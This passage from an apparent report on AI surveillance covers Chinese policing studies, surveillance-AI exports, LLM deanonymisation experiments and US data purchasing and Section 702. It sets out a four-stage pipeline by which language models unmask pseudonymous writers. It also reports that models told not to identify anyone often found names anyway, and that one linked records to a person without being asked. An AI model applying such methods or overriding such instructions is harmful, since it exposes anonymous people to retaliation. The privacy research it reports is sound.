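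Xu, a political scientist, tested the prediction on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police surveillance system that reached different places at different times. Its first phase linked population databases with internet monitoring and identity-card scanners in hotels and stations. Some prefectures had completed this phase by 2005. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. A later phase added networks of street cameras. Xu compared changes in counties after they got the system with changes in other counties over the same years.

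Counties that had completed the first phase spent 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. Using a second method, which accounts for each county's earlier spending, Xu estimated an increase of 3.6 per cent, and treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Counties that piloted the cameras arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year, or one more for every ten counties. The average was 0.13, so this nearly doubled the number of arrests.

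Relative to other counties, those with the first phase spent about 29 million yuan more on security and about 31 million yuan less on welfare. Their welfare spending still grew, but more slowly. Education spending showed no clear change.

Some of Xu's other evidence is weaker. He treats lower harvests of grain, cotton and oil crops in counties with cameras as a sign that officials were neglecting farmers. But the pilots were meant for cities, and the counties that installed street cameras may have been turning farmland into suburbs faster than their neighbours. Xu controls for population and local industry, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

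Little of what Xu studied was AI. The first phase relied mostly on databases and card scanners, and facial recognition was added only later. So a regime can gain from surveillance without machine learning, and a study of facial recognition measures the effect of adding it to a system that already worked. Xu also did not measure unrest. His results show that police with better information arrested more people, but those arrests may have done little to keep the government safe.

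### Whether surveillance misinforms rulers

Xu's theory depends on surveillance giving the ruler accurate information, and there is support for this view. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a survey of research on digital dictatorship, describes Seva Gunitsky's 2015 argument that social media give autocrats more accurate information about their populations, a benefit that scholars usually attribute to elections.

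The opposite argument is that fear gives people who know the state is watching a reason to hide what they think, and that better surveillance strengthens that reason. A ruler could end up with excellent records of people who are hiding their views. Xu found that by 2017 the gap in arrests between counties with cameras and other counties had closed, which is a possible sign of this. He suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that citizens may have learned to hide their views, but his data can't distinguish between these explanations.

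Both views can be right, because they concern different kinds of information. A camera can show who attended a demonstration, but not how many equally angry people stayed at home. A government may therefore learn more about individuals while understanding public opinion less well.

Protests are also a source of information. To defend their news data, Beraja and colleagues cite an argument that reports of local unrest help the central government learn what local governments would rather conceal. If so, police AI that dampens local protest also deprives the central government of one of its better sources. The local officials who buy the technology benefit from fewer protests, but the central government may not. Officials in Xinjiang who skipped their checks similarly left the platform there with inaccurate information.

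Neither Xu nor the economists measured what China's leaders believed, so their work can't settle the question. It does suggest that a ruler can be good at finding known opponents and still be surprised by everyone else. For the claim that AI surveillance concentrates power, this means that more control over individuals need not make a ruler's power more secure.

### Who imports the technology

The firms that China's police helped to build also sell abroad. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Among the hundred largest economies, China had customers in 83 and the United States in 57.

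They report that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI. This is true only relative to their other imports. Mature democracies bought more in absolute terms, averaging 18.2 deals each against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. The latter generally import less of other advanced technologies, partly because they tend to be poorer, but they nearly catch up in surveillance AI.

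Chinese and American suppliers differ more sharply. An average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 deals with Chinese firms and 0.8 with American ones, while an average mature democracy made 1.6 with Chinese firms and 2.4 with American ones. China's exports of other advanced technologies did not lean towards autocracies and weak democracies in this way. American companies' limits on sales probably did not create China's position in this market. Microsoft, IBM and Google have each adopted a policy against some of these sales, but the earliest, Microsoft's, dates from 2018, and American exports leaned towards mature democracies even more before then. The figures therefore give little support to the idea that American firms withdrew on principle and Chinese firms took their customers.

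The pattern inside China is partly repeated abroad. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater unrest, with no sign of a rise beforehand. Mature democracies were not, and the economists found no link between unrest and purchases from the United States either. Election quality also declined in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese AI in turbulent years, but not in mature democracies that bought it. The decline appeared less clearly among autocracies and weak democracies that bought from American firms, which suggests that a government determined to tighten control will use whichever supplier it can get.

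It is much less certain whether the technology helps such governments survive. One of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported an above-median amount of Chinese AI during periods of high unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If the imports made no difference, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in nine. The countries were also buying Chinese weapons at such times. Beraja and colleagues therefore treat the AI purchases and the worsening elections as two results of a government's decision to tighten control, and do not claim that one caused the other.

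## An experiment in identifying anonymous internet users with language models

Deanonymisation identifies the person behind something written or done anonymously or under a pseudonym, such as a forum post or a list of film ratings. A determined investigator could always do this to a few people by reading everything they had written and following up the clues. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can do it to thousands of people at once in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Their experiment tests how far practical obscurity still protects people who write under pseudonyms.

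### From film ratings to free text

Removing names from a set of records often does not make them anonymous, because a combination of ordinary facts can identify a person. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated that a postal code, a date of birth and a gender were enough to identify about 87 per cent of Americans.

Netflix later released the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, compared these ratings with those on the Internet Movie Database, a public website. Their method gave more weight to films that few people had rated, tolerated small errors in scores and dates, and accepted a match only if it clearly stood out from the alternatives. It identified the Netflix records of known users, which revealed their apparent political preferences.

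The attack needed a table of ratings, but most of what people reveal about themselves online is in sentences, which a human once had to read and turn into data. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models could infer personal attributes, such as a writer's location, occupation and income, from ordinary text. Neither anonymising the text nor the training meant to stop models from doing harm prevented this. But knowing that a writer is a nurse in Leeds still leaves thousands of candidates. Lermen and colleagues automated the remaining step of finding the person among the candidates.

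### Four stages

The experiment had four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate. In the extract stage, a language model reads a user's posts and summarises what they reveal about the writer, including details mentioned only in passing. In the search stage, software turns each summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and finds the closest candidates among thousands of profiles. In the reason stage, a language model compares these candidates, picks the most likely one or none, and checks the choice against the evidence.

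To calibrate, the software gives each match a confidence score, and whoever runs it ignores matches below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold raises precision, the share of identifications that are right, but lowers recall, the share of all true matches that the software finds. The Netflix attack already included searching and calibrating, so the main additions are reading free text and evaluating a shortlist.

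### Tests that spare anonymous people

Researchers need to know the right answers to score the software's guesses, but identifying the owner of a truly anonymous account would expose that person. Lermen and colleagues therefore used people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then tested whether the software could match the accounts to the profiles. In other tests, they split a Reddit user's history in two and treated the parts as separate accounts, so they knew the parts matched without needing to know who the user was.

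Both methods make the task easier than it would be in practice. Someone who links to their own CV isn't hiding their identity and may be careless about what else they reveal. Two parts of one account also resemble each other more than a person's official account resembles a secret one. The researchers accept that real attacks would probably identify a smaller share of people than theirs did.

### What the software found

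In the simplest test, a language model with access to web search received descriptions of 338 Hacker News users. It correctly identified 226 of them, or 67 per cent. It named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for almost all the others, so 90 per cent of its identifications were right.

Web search makes it hard to separate the model's contribution from the search engine's, so the researchers ran the four-stage version on fixed sets of candidates. In their largest test, they started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. An employer or a stalker who knows someone's name and wants to find their pseudonymous posts would face the same task. The table gives the recall in three such tests, with the threshold set so that 99 per cent of identifications were right.

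| Test | Candidate accounts | Recall with language models | Recall with the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| From a Reddit user's older posts to their newer ones | 10,000 | 38.4% | 0.2% |
| From a Reddit user's posts in one film forum to their posts in others | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |

In the LinkedIn test, searching by similarity alone found only 4.4 per cent of people at the same precision. Most of the gain came from having a model reason about the shortlist.

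The contrast between 45.1 and 0.1 per cent exaggerates how weak the older method is. It needs structured data, and the researchers had to adapt it to a list of 332 attributes such as employers and programming languages. It still works well on film ratings. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack on groups of 1,000 subscribers. Given eight slightly inaccurate ratings, the older method identified more than 98 per cent of targets, and AI agents running on GPT-5 identified 99 per cent. Given only two ratings, GPT-5 identified 79.2 per cent, the older method 56.0 per cent and Claude 4.5 only 53.3 per cent. The largest advantage of language models is therefore their ability to use ordinary prose.

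The film-forum test was hard because the software could use only what people had written about films, and nearly half of them had mentioned just one film in both places. People who had written more were much easier to identify. At 99 per cent precision, the software identified 1.2 per cent of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 17 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

One test did involve people who had been promised some privacy. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had already matched six of them to named people. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The software proposed names for 11. The researchers rejected two that contradicted the transcripts and judged the other nine to be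 right, but they could not confirm any of the nine because they had no list of true names.

The success rate depends on which interviews are included and what counts as a match. Nine is 27 per cent of the 33 scientists, but 7 per cent of all 125. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) later found matches for 43, or 3.4 per cent, of the full set of 1,250 interviews with people in many occupations. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, counted 53, including cases in which the evidence led only to a small group, such as the co-authors of a paper.

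### A cheaper investigator

The web-search test cost between $1 and $4 per profile. At that price, a million profiles would cost $1 million to $4 million. Including the cost of failed attempts, each correct identification in the Hacker News test cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

Lermen and colleagues say the same work could take a human investigator hours. At two hours a profile, a million profiles would keep 1,000 investigators busy for a year. The researchers note that the models relied on clues a skilled investigator would also recognise, as Staab and colleagues had observed about inferring personal traits. The models make the work cheaper, which matters most to people whom nobody would have paid an investigator to find. A police force willing to spend weeks on a case could already threaten a prominent dissident's anonymity, but a nurse who complained anonymously about her hospital was usually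 safe.

Recall falls only slowly as the number of candidates grows. At 90 per cent precision, it dropped from 68.3 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55.2 per cent with 89,000. The researchers roughly project that it would be 45 per cent with a million. A government that buys commercial data could also match people against richer records than the researchers had.

### When most people have no match

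The 99 per cent precision applies only to the conditions of the LinkedIn test, in which everyone had an account among the candidates. If a government searched a forum for secret accounts belonging to all its employees, most of them would have no account there, so the matches could be less reliable.

Suppose it searches for a million people, of whom 1 per cent, or 10,000, have an account on the forum. With a recall of 45.1 per cent, the software finds 4,510 of those accounts. In the test, it made one wrong identification for every 99 right ones, or about 0.46 wrong identifications for every 100 people searched for. If that rate holds, a million searches produce about 4,560 wrong identifications. Precision therefore falls from 99 per cent to about 50 per cent, although the software itself has not changed.

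Lermen and colleagues give the general formula:

precision = (m × r) ÷ (m × r + m × w + (1 − m) × v)

Here m is the share of people who have a match, r is the recall, w is the rate of wrong guesses for people who have a match, and v is the rate for people who have none. When m is small, the number of wrong identifications depends almost entirely on v. The LinkedIn test could not measure v because it included nobody without a match, so the example assumes that v equals w. The true v may well be higher, because without a match there is no right account for the search to choose over a wrong one. If v were 1 per cent, the search would produce almost 10,000 wrong identifications, and fewer than a third of all identifications would be right.

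Each wrong identification links somebody to posts they never wrote. An official who has heard that the system is 99 per cent precise would treat the link as nearly certain when the odds are about even. The mistakes would look convincing, because the software selects accounts whose apparent owners resemble the person in job, town and interests. An official who checks the match against those same details will find that they agree. The accused person then has to prove that the account isn't theirs, which may be impossible without the platform's login records or a confession from the real author.

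A stricter threshold reduces this danger. Lermen and colleagues tested Reddit accounts with and without a match, and estimated that the software could still achieve at least 9 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. At that rate, a million searches would produce nine correct identifications and one wrong one.

This estimate is much less certain than it looks. The test included 5,000 accounts without a match, and a single wrong guess among them would imply about 200 wrong identifications in a million, so the estimate can hold only if there were none at the chosen threshold. Even then, by the usual statistical rule, the true rate could be as high as about 0.06 per cent, or 600 wrong identifications alongside the nine right ones. Only a much larger test could show whether the original estimate or this upper limit is closer to the true rate.

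Whoever runs the system also chooses the threshold. A company that fears lawsuits might set it high. Officials in Xinjiang sent people to camps because they could not yet clear them of suspicion, and those officials would have had little reason to set a high threshold.

### Newer models and older data

Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and data to prevent misuse, so nobody outside the team can repeat the Hacker News experiment exactly. Other researchers have since tested the same ability on different material.

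Wen and Li had a language model write 822 interviews from public facts about real people. They therefore knew the correct identity behind each interview, which is not known for certain for the Anthropic interviews. They tried 15 combinations of models and settings, and the best five identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All the people had identified themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their lives, so the result is a poor guide to how often the average person could be identified.

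Without search, three open-weight models still identified 15 to 28 per cent of the people from what they had learned in training. In November, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) went further in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, giving models a single text with no web access and no list of candidates. The texts included 15,136 confidential reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. The reviews had never been published, and the co-author who had helped to run the conference did the tests himself so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of them.

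The same model gave the right username for 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments, and for 69 per cent of those by users with more than 500 posts in the past year. A username is not a legal name, but someone who opens a second account to write about something sensitive may now have to worry that their style and interests will link it to their first.

These results depend on how much of a person's writing was in the models' training data. Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model, did not identify the author of any of the 91 stories by writers it rated as unknown. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79 per cent of comments in a forum for C++ programmers, but only 13 per cent in a forum for questions about anthropology. People who publish a lot are therefore most at risk of being identified from a single text, while people who publish little still have considerable protection from this method.

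The models' confidence scores help an attacker decide which answers to believe. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 reported a confidence of 25 per cent or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87 per cent of those were right. That is accurate enough to help choose whom to investigate, but an error rate of about one in eight is far too high to support an accusation.

Ko and colleagues used a much older leak, the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 without its users' names. After removing histories in which people had searched for their own names, the researchers selected 40 that were rich in clues, such as repeated searches about the same places or jobs. An AI agent with web access made ten identifications that the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. These identifications linked searches about illness, debt or a family crisis to named people.

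An attacker may not have to ask for a name. In another test, Ko and colleagues gave the agents an ordinary analytical task involving one anonymous and one named set of records. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases without being asked to identify anyone.

### Defences for anonymous users

People usually anonymise a text with software that masks names, places and dates. Wen and Li ran such software on 143 of their interviews, all of which at least one model had identified. Afterwards, at least one model could still identify 85.3 per cent of them. The remaining clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a person's role together with a project and the years they worked on it.

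Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the models' average success rate from 75.1 to 34.2 per cent. But a researcher can hardly rely on an interview that contains invented facts. Some models also treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept the right name.

Li and colleagues built a tool that finds the details in a transcript that could identify the speaker and rewrites only those passages. They tested it on their 53 identifiable Anthropic interviews against three AI attackers. The tool's best versions left between zero and seven people identifiable, depending on the attacker, compared with 26 to 40 after standard masking. The rewritten interviews kept 72 to 76 per cent of the information a researcher might want, compared with 95.6 per cent after masking. At its strictest setting, a method with a mathematical privacy guarantee protected everyone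 but preserved none of that information. The new tool has no such guarantee, and because transcripts stay in circulation, better models may later identify people whom today's models cannot.

Someone who writes under a pseudonym has more trouble staying anonymous than someone who releases a transcript, because an attacker can combine years of posts. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) criticises earlier rewriting tools for protecting each text separately and proposes disguising a whole account history instead. Desai and colleagues found that having an AI model rephrase a text helps only partly, because the content still contains clues. Deleting old posts does not remove them from models already trained on them. The film-forum results suggest that posting less under any one name helps, though it means giving up much of what people join a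 forum for.

People can also hide their identity from the company that runs a chatbot by sending their questions through an intermediary that removes their name and internet address. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether the company could still recognise former customers from the text of their questions. This protection was weaker for programmers than for users of a general chatbot. The company could link at least one conversation to the right person for 50 to 75 per cent of about 30 programmers, and for up to about 10 per cent of the general chatbot's users. Rewriting the text made almost no difference. The method also wrongly matched up to 10 per cent of strangers, so if strangers and former customers were equally numerous, about half of the people it matched on the general chatbot would be strangers.

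Lermen and colleagues recommend that platforms make it harder to copy posts in bulk and that AI companies watch for misuse of their models. But they doubt that AI companies can block deanonymisation, since its stages look like ordinary summarising and ranking. Wen and Li tested a simpler safeguard, an instruction not to identify anyone. It reduced the average success rate to 21.6 per cent, a larger reduction than any change to the text produced. But the rate ranged from 0 to 58 per cent across models, and in 37 per cent of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave the instruction out.

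## The United States: joining government files and buying commercial data

The United States government has been acquiring much richer records than the public posts used in the deanonymisation experiments. Federal agencies are joining files that they used to keep apart and buying commercial data that they would need a warrant to demand. This capacity grew through smaller decisions, most of which had some other purpose, and no single law or order was intended to create a national surveillance system.

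### The programme that Congress stopped

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Total Information Awareness in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The programme aimed to develop software that could search travel bookings, payments, medical files and other records together for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. Critics in both parties objected that it treated the whole population as suspects. Congress restricted the programme in February 2003 and ended its funding that September.

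Congress exempted some of the tools from the ban so that the government could keep them for foreign intelligence, and Shane Harris reported in the *National Journal* in 2006 that major projects had continued under new names at a research unit based at the NSA. Still, Congress could vote against Total Information Awareness because it had a name and a budget, while the data-sharing agreements and purchases of recent years have not given it a comparable program to vote against.

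### Tax records and immigration enforcement

The Privacy Act of 1974 allows one agency to pass a person's records to another only with that person's consent or under a listed exception. The exceptions are broad. One covers any "routine use" that an agency has announced in advance and that is compatible with its reason for collecting the data. But a transfer usually required two agencies to negotiate, and either could refuse.

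In March 2025 President Donald Trump made it much harder for agencies to refuse to share records. His order against "information silos" told agency heads to give officials chosen by the administration full access to unclassified records, as far as the law allowed, and to withdraw guidance that hindered sharing. Its stated aim of finding waste and fraud is a fair reason to compare files, since finding pensions still paid to dead people requires checking the payments against a register of deaths. But that check needs only a few details from two files, while the order covered unclassified records in general. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, see Social Security records while a lawsuit over its access continued.

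The government has also shared tax records for purposes other than fighting fraud. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to give the immigration agency ICE the addresses of some people it wanted to find. Tax law keeps such information confidential except in certain criminal investigations. In May a federal judge, Dabney Friedrich, refused to block the agreement because, as written, it kept to that exception. ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the tax agency supplied about 47,000. In November another judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, found that the sharing was probably unlawful and suspended it while the case continued.

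The two rulings are compatible, because Friedrich reviewed the agreement and Kollar-Kotelly reviewed what officials did under it. By the second ruling, ICE had held the addresses for three months. Many immigrants without legal status had filed tax returns on the understanding that the tax agency would keep their details confidential, so sharing those details with ICE was also function creep.

Agencies need software that can work across joined files. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, has supplied ICE for more than a decade. One of its tools, FALCON-SA, linked government and commercial databases and showed investigators connections they had not known about, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, published in July 2026. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help it choose whom to deport and track each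 case through to removal.

### Location data without a warrant

Government agencies also get data from data brokers, companies that collect personal data from many sources and sell it. A weather or prayer app may record where a phone is, and the record can pass through several companies before a government agency buys it.

The Defense Department acknowledges that it buys commercial data but hasn't revealed how much. Just Security compiled the public information from documents and press reports. In 2020 Motherboard reported that the military's Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. The Defense Intelligence Agency receives smartphone location data that includes devices in the United States. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows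 by more than 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes people's browsing history and the contents of their messages.

The law that permits this developed in stages. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and for most searches the police need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they give to someone else, such as the cheques they write or the phone numbers they dial, which pass through a bank or telephone company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. It made little difference to most people when there were few such records, but smartphones now send companies data about their owners' movements all day.

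In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court limited the doctrine by holding that the police needed a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used.

*Chatrie v. United States* took this further in June 2026. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been near the building around the time of the robbery. One of them belonged to Okello Chatrie. He had opted in to Google's location history, so the government could argue that he had given the data away. The Court ruled 6–3 that he still had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that phone users do not give up that protection "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer,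 2026). The ruling applied even though the police had asked for only two hours of data, as the law firm ZwillGen noted in *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026). The Court left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Neither case involved a purchase. Agencies argue that *Carpenter* restricts what the government can force a company to hand over, and that a broker who sells data is under no compulsion. The result depends on how the government gets the data more than on what the data reveals:

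| How the government gets the data | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| It makes a phone company hand over a week of location records | It needs a warrant (*Carpenter*) |
| It makes Google hand over two hours of location history | This is a search, and the government needs a valid warrant (*Chatrie*) |
| It buys location data from a broker | Agencies say they need no warrant, and neither ruling decided the point |
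| It collects an American's messages to a foreign intelligence target | It needs no individual warrant (Section 702) |

*Chatrie* makes the agencies' argument harder to defend, though it doesn't defeat it. If people keep an interest in their location records after giving them to Google, it is odd that they should lose it when an app company sells similar records. But the Court said that the police intruded on Chatrie's privacy when they *demanded* the information, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026). A government lawyer can point out that an agency doesn't demand data when it buys it. People who don't know that an agency has bought their data will also struggle to bring a case that would settle the question.

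Congress could settle by statute whether federal agencies may buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act with support from both parties. The bill would have banned such purchases for certain sensitive data, but the Senate never took it up.

### Americans' messages in foreign intelligence

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, after revelations that the government had spied on civil rights activists, anti-war protesters and political opponents (Goitein, 2026, testimony to Congress). Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. A special court approves the agencies' general procedures each year but not the individual targets.

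KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) puts the number of targets at nearly 350,000 a year. Some of them talk to Americans, whose side of the conversation ends up in the same databases. Federal agents can then search for an American by name without a warrant. A bipartisan group of lawmakers has tried for almost two decades to require specific court approval for such searches.

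Intelligence officials say that a warrant requirement would endanger national security. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress that agencies shouldn't need separate permission to look at information they had already collected lawfully. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, credits Section 702 with helping to foil terrorist plots and catch spies. But these successes mainly support collecting foreigners' messages, which the main reform would still allow. Opponents of a warrant therefore have to argue more narrowly that searches for Americans' messages are often urgent, or that agents need to make them before they have enough evidence to persuade a judge.

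Courts disagree about those searches. The federal appeals court in New York said in *Hasbajrami* that each search for an American must itself be reasonable, and suggested that some might need a warrant. The surveillance court instead assesses the programme as a whole and finds that its rules give enough protection. The Texas article agrees with the surveillance court, because a phone can hold a record of someone's whole life while a foreign intelligence database holds only messages with selected foreigners. This argument works well for an American who once wrote to a target, but less well for somebody whose family or work is abroad.

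Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) explains that surveillance continues because existing court orders remain valid until 17 March 2027. In April the House had voted 235–191 for a renewal with limited changes, such as requiring FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans in advance. The Senate voted 52–47 against taking up the bill, partly because it contained an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but that companies might start refusing to cooperate. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wanted to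 attach a renewal to a larger bill before the newly elected Congress met. In *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), the campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations opposed using the annual defence bill for this. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill at the start of December.

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who led the opposition to Total Information Awareness in 2003, is again among the leading opponents. He told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, which gives him a chance to push for changes that he doesn't have with purchases from data brokers.

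### Searching by meaning

The deanonymisation experiments started from one person's profile or writing and looked for a match. With a language model, an analyst can also start with a characteristic and ask for everyone who has it. Just Security gives the example of asking who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against ICE.

During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights, anti-war and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 per agent. An AI model that can read messages and purchased records could roughly profile far more people with a much smaller staff. This supports one part of the claim that AI concentrates power, namely that surveillance would require fewer people to carry it out.

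A 2024 government framework for purchased data asks each agency to decide whether a dataset is sensitive, for instance because it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifiable information or reveals a pattern of life over an extended period. Each agency interprets those terms for itself and chooses its own safeguards. Agencies also assess each dataset separately, as they do under the British rules on bulk datasets. In June 2026 Trump rescinded a separate Biden-era memorandum on national security AI. Its replacement requires agencies to respect privacy law but doesn't specify how.

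Section 702 has firmer rules, but Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models weaken three of them. Patel works with the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance. One rule requires agencies to delete data after five years unless somebody has reviewed it and found possible intelligence value. If a model might find connections that a person would miss, analysts have a reason to mark more material as valuable and keep it. Under another rule, agencies replace an American's name in intelligence reports with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must file a request. A model might work out the name from the context, as the models in the deanonymisation experiments did, leaving no request to check.

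The rule on searches matters most. It gives Americans extra protection when an analyst searches for an American's name, email address or other identifier, and the agency keeps a record of each of these searches. But an analyst can ask a model who is organising a protest without entering any identifier, and the model may return an American whose messages never use the word "protest". A later reviewer would find the general question in the log, but no record of a decision to look into that person.

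The surveillance court has partly anticipated this. In 2023 it allowed the NSA to let machines label and organise Section 702 data without treating this as a search, and in 2024 it approved a CIA system that processes data on arrival. But it held that the ordinary rules apply once a system shows information to a person or puts it to use. At that point a human analyst has to begin the search, and needs a foreign intelligence purpose, search terms that aren't too broad, and a written justification based on facts.

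Under those rules, a speculative search for domestic protesters would be unlawful whether or not a model ran it, so Patel's worry that models can evade the limits on searching is too broad. Her narrower point still holds, because a question with a genuine foreign purpose, such as who is helping a foreign group organise protests, could pass the general test and bring up Americans without triggering the rules meant for them. A court order might be the best remedy for a search that names an American, but a warrant requirement triggered by names would also miss this kind of search.

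People outside the agencies do not know how often any of this happens. The court opinions are heavily redacted, and the Texas article infers from the visible parts that the NSA and CIA tools resemble search engines with language models. Patel describes ways safeguards could fail but cites no documented case in which a model has caused such a failure.

Language models also make mistakes. One study that Just Security cites found that five models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by between 20 and 60 per cent. Somebody can check whether a model has identified a building correctly by going to look, but if it flags a man as a future attacker and he never attacks anyone, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something changed his mind. An analyst who ignores the flag risks blame if an attack follows, while a false alarm harms the man, who may end up on a watchlist.

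### Whether audit logs are enough

Immigration officials say they are enforcing existing law and need data to find traffickers, other criminals, and people whom judges have ordered to leave the country. Investigators in such cases often need records from several agencies, but when they already have a suspect, they can usually ask a judge for a warrant. Purchased data is most useful when they have no suspect and want to search everybody. The police in Midlothian also had no suspect, but they still went to a judge, who could at least limit the search to one building and a short period.

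Palantir says that it isn't building a central database of Americans, that its customers control their own data, and that its software limits abuse through access controls and audit logs. Access controls determine which employees can open which records, and audit logs record what each employee does. Both help against an officer who tries to look up a former girlfriend, since the officer either can't open the file or leaves a trace.

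Access controls and logs offer much less protection when the agency itself wants the search. Access controls carry out the agency's policy, so if its leaders decide that immigration officers may use tax addresses, the software will give the officers access. Logs help only if somebody independent reads them and has the power to object. The Texas article calls the FBI's history of breaking the Section 702 search rules "especially egregious", despite the written justifications that the rules require. But outsiders could discover the breaches because records existed and a court reviewed the programme, and Congress and the FBI then tightened the rules. ICE's use of joined files and purchased data has no comparable yearly court review.

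Logs are also less useful to an inspector when an officer asks a model a general question than when the officer looks up specific names. To check the model's answer, the inspector would need to know which records it read, whom it left out and why it ranked one person above another. Running the search again might not produce the same list, because models can give different answers to the same question. An agency could reduce the problem by saving each answer with the records behind it, but even then nobody could fully reconstruct why the model gave that answer.

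### Evidence of chilling effects

Surveillance can also affect people no officer ever looks up. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech, reading or association because somebody may be watching. The effect is hard to measure because researchers have to count things people didn't do. The Snowden disclosures of June 2013 made it easier to measure because they suddenly told the public much more about surveillance that had existed for years.

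In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles before and after the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, using data from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose articles on subjects such as car bombs and the Taliban from a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views had been rising and stood at about 3.0 million a month just before June 2013. Within two months they had fallen by roughly 27 per cent, to about 2.2 million, and they had not recovered by the end of the study. Penney found no similar change in groups of articles on less sensitive subjects.

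The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to articles about terrorism, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. A return to normal would not easily explain why views kept drifting down for another year. The counts also include readers worldwide, so they can't show how Americans in particular reacted.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google searches. For *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, they had people rate how likely each of 282 search terms was to get someone into trouble, and tracked searches for those terms in 11 countries. After the disclosures, people searched less for terms they might expect to get them into trouble with the American government. The two findings use different measures but depend on the same event.

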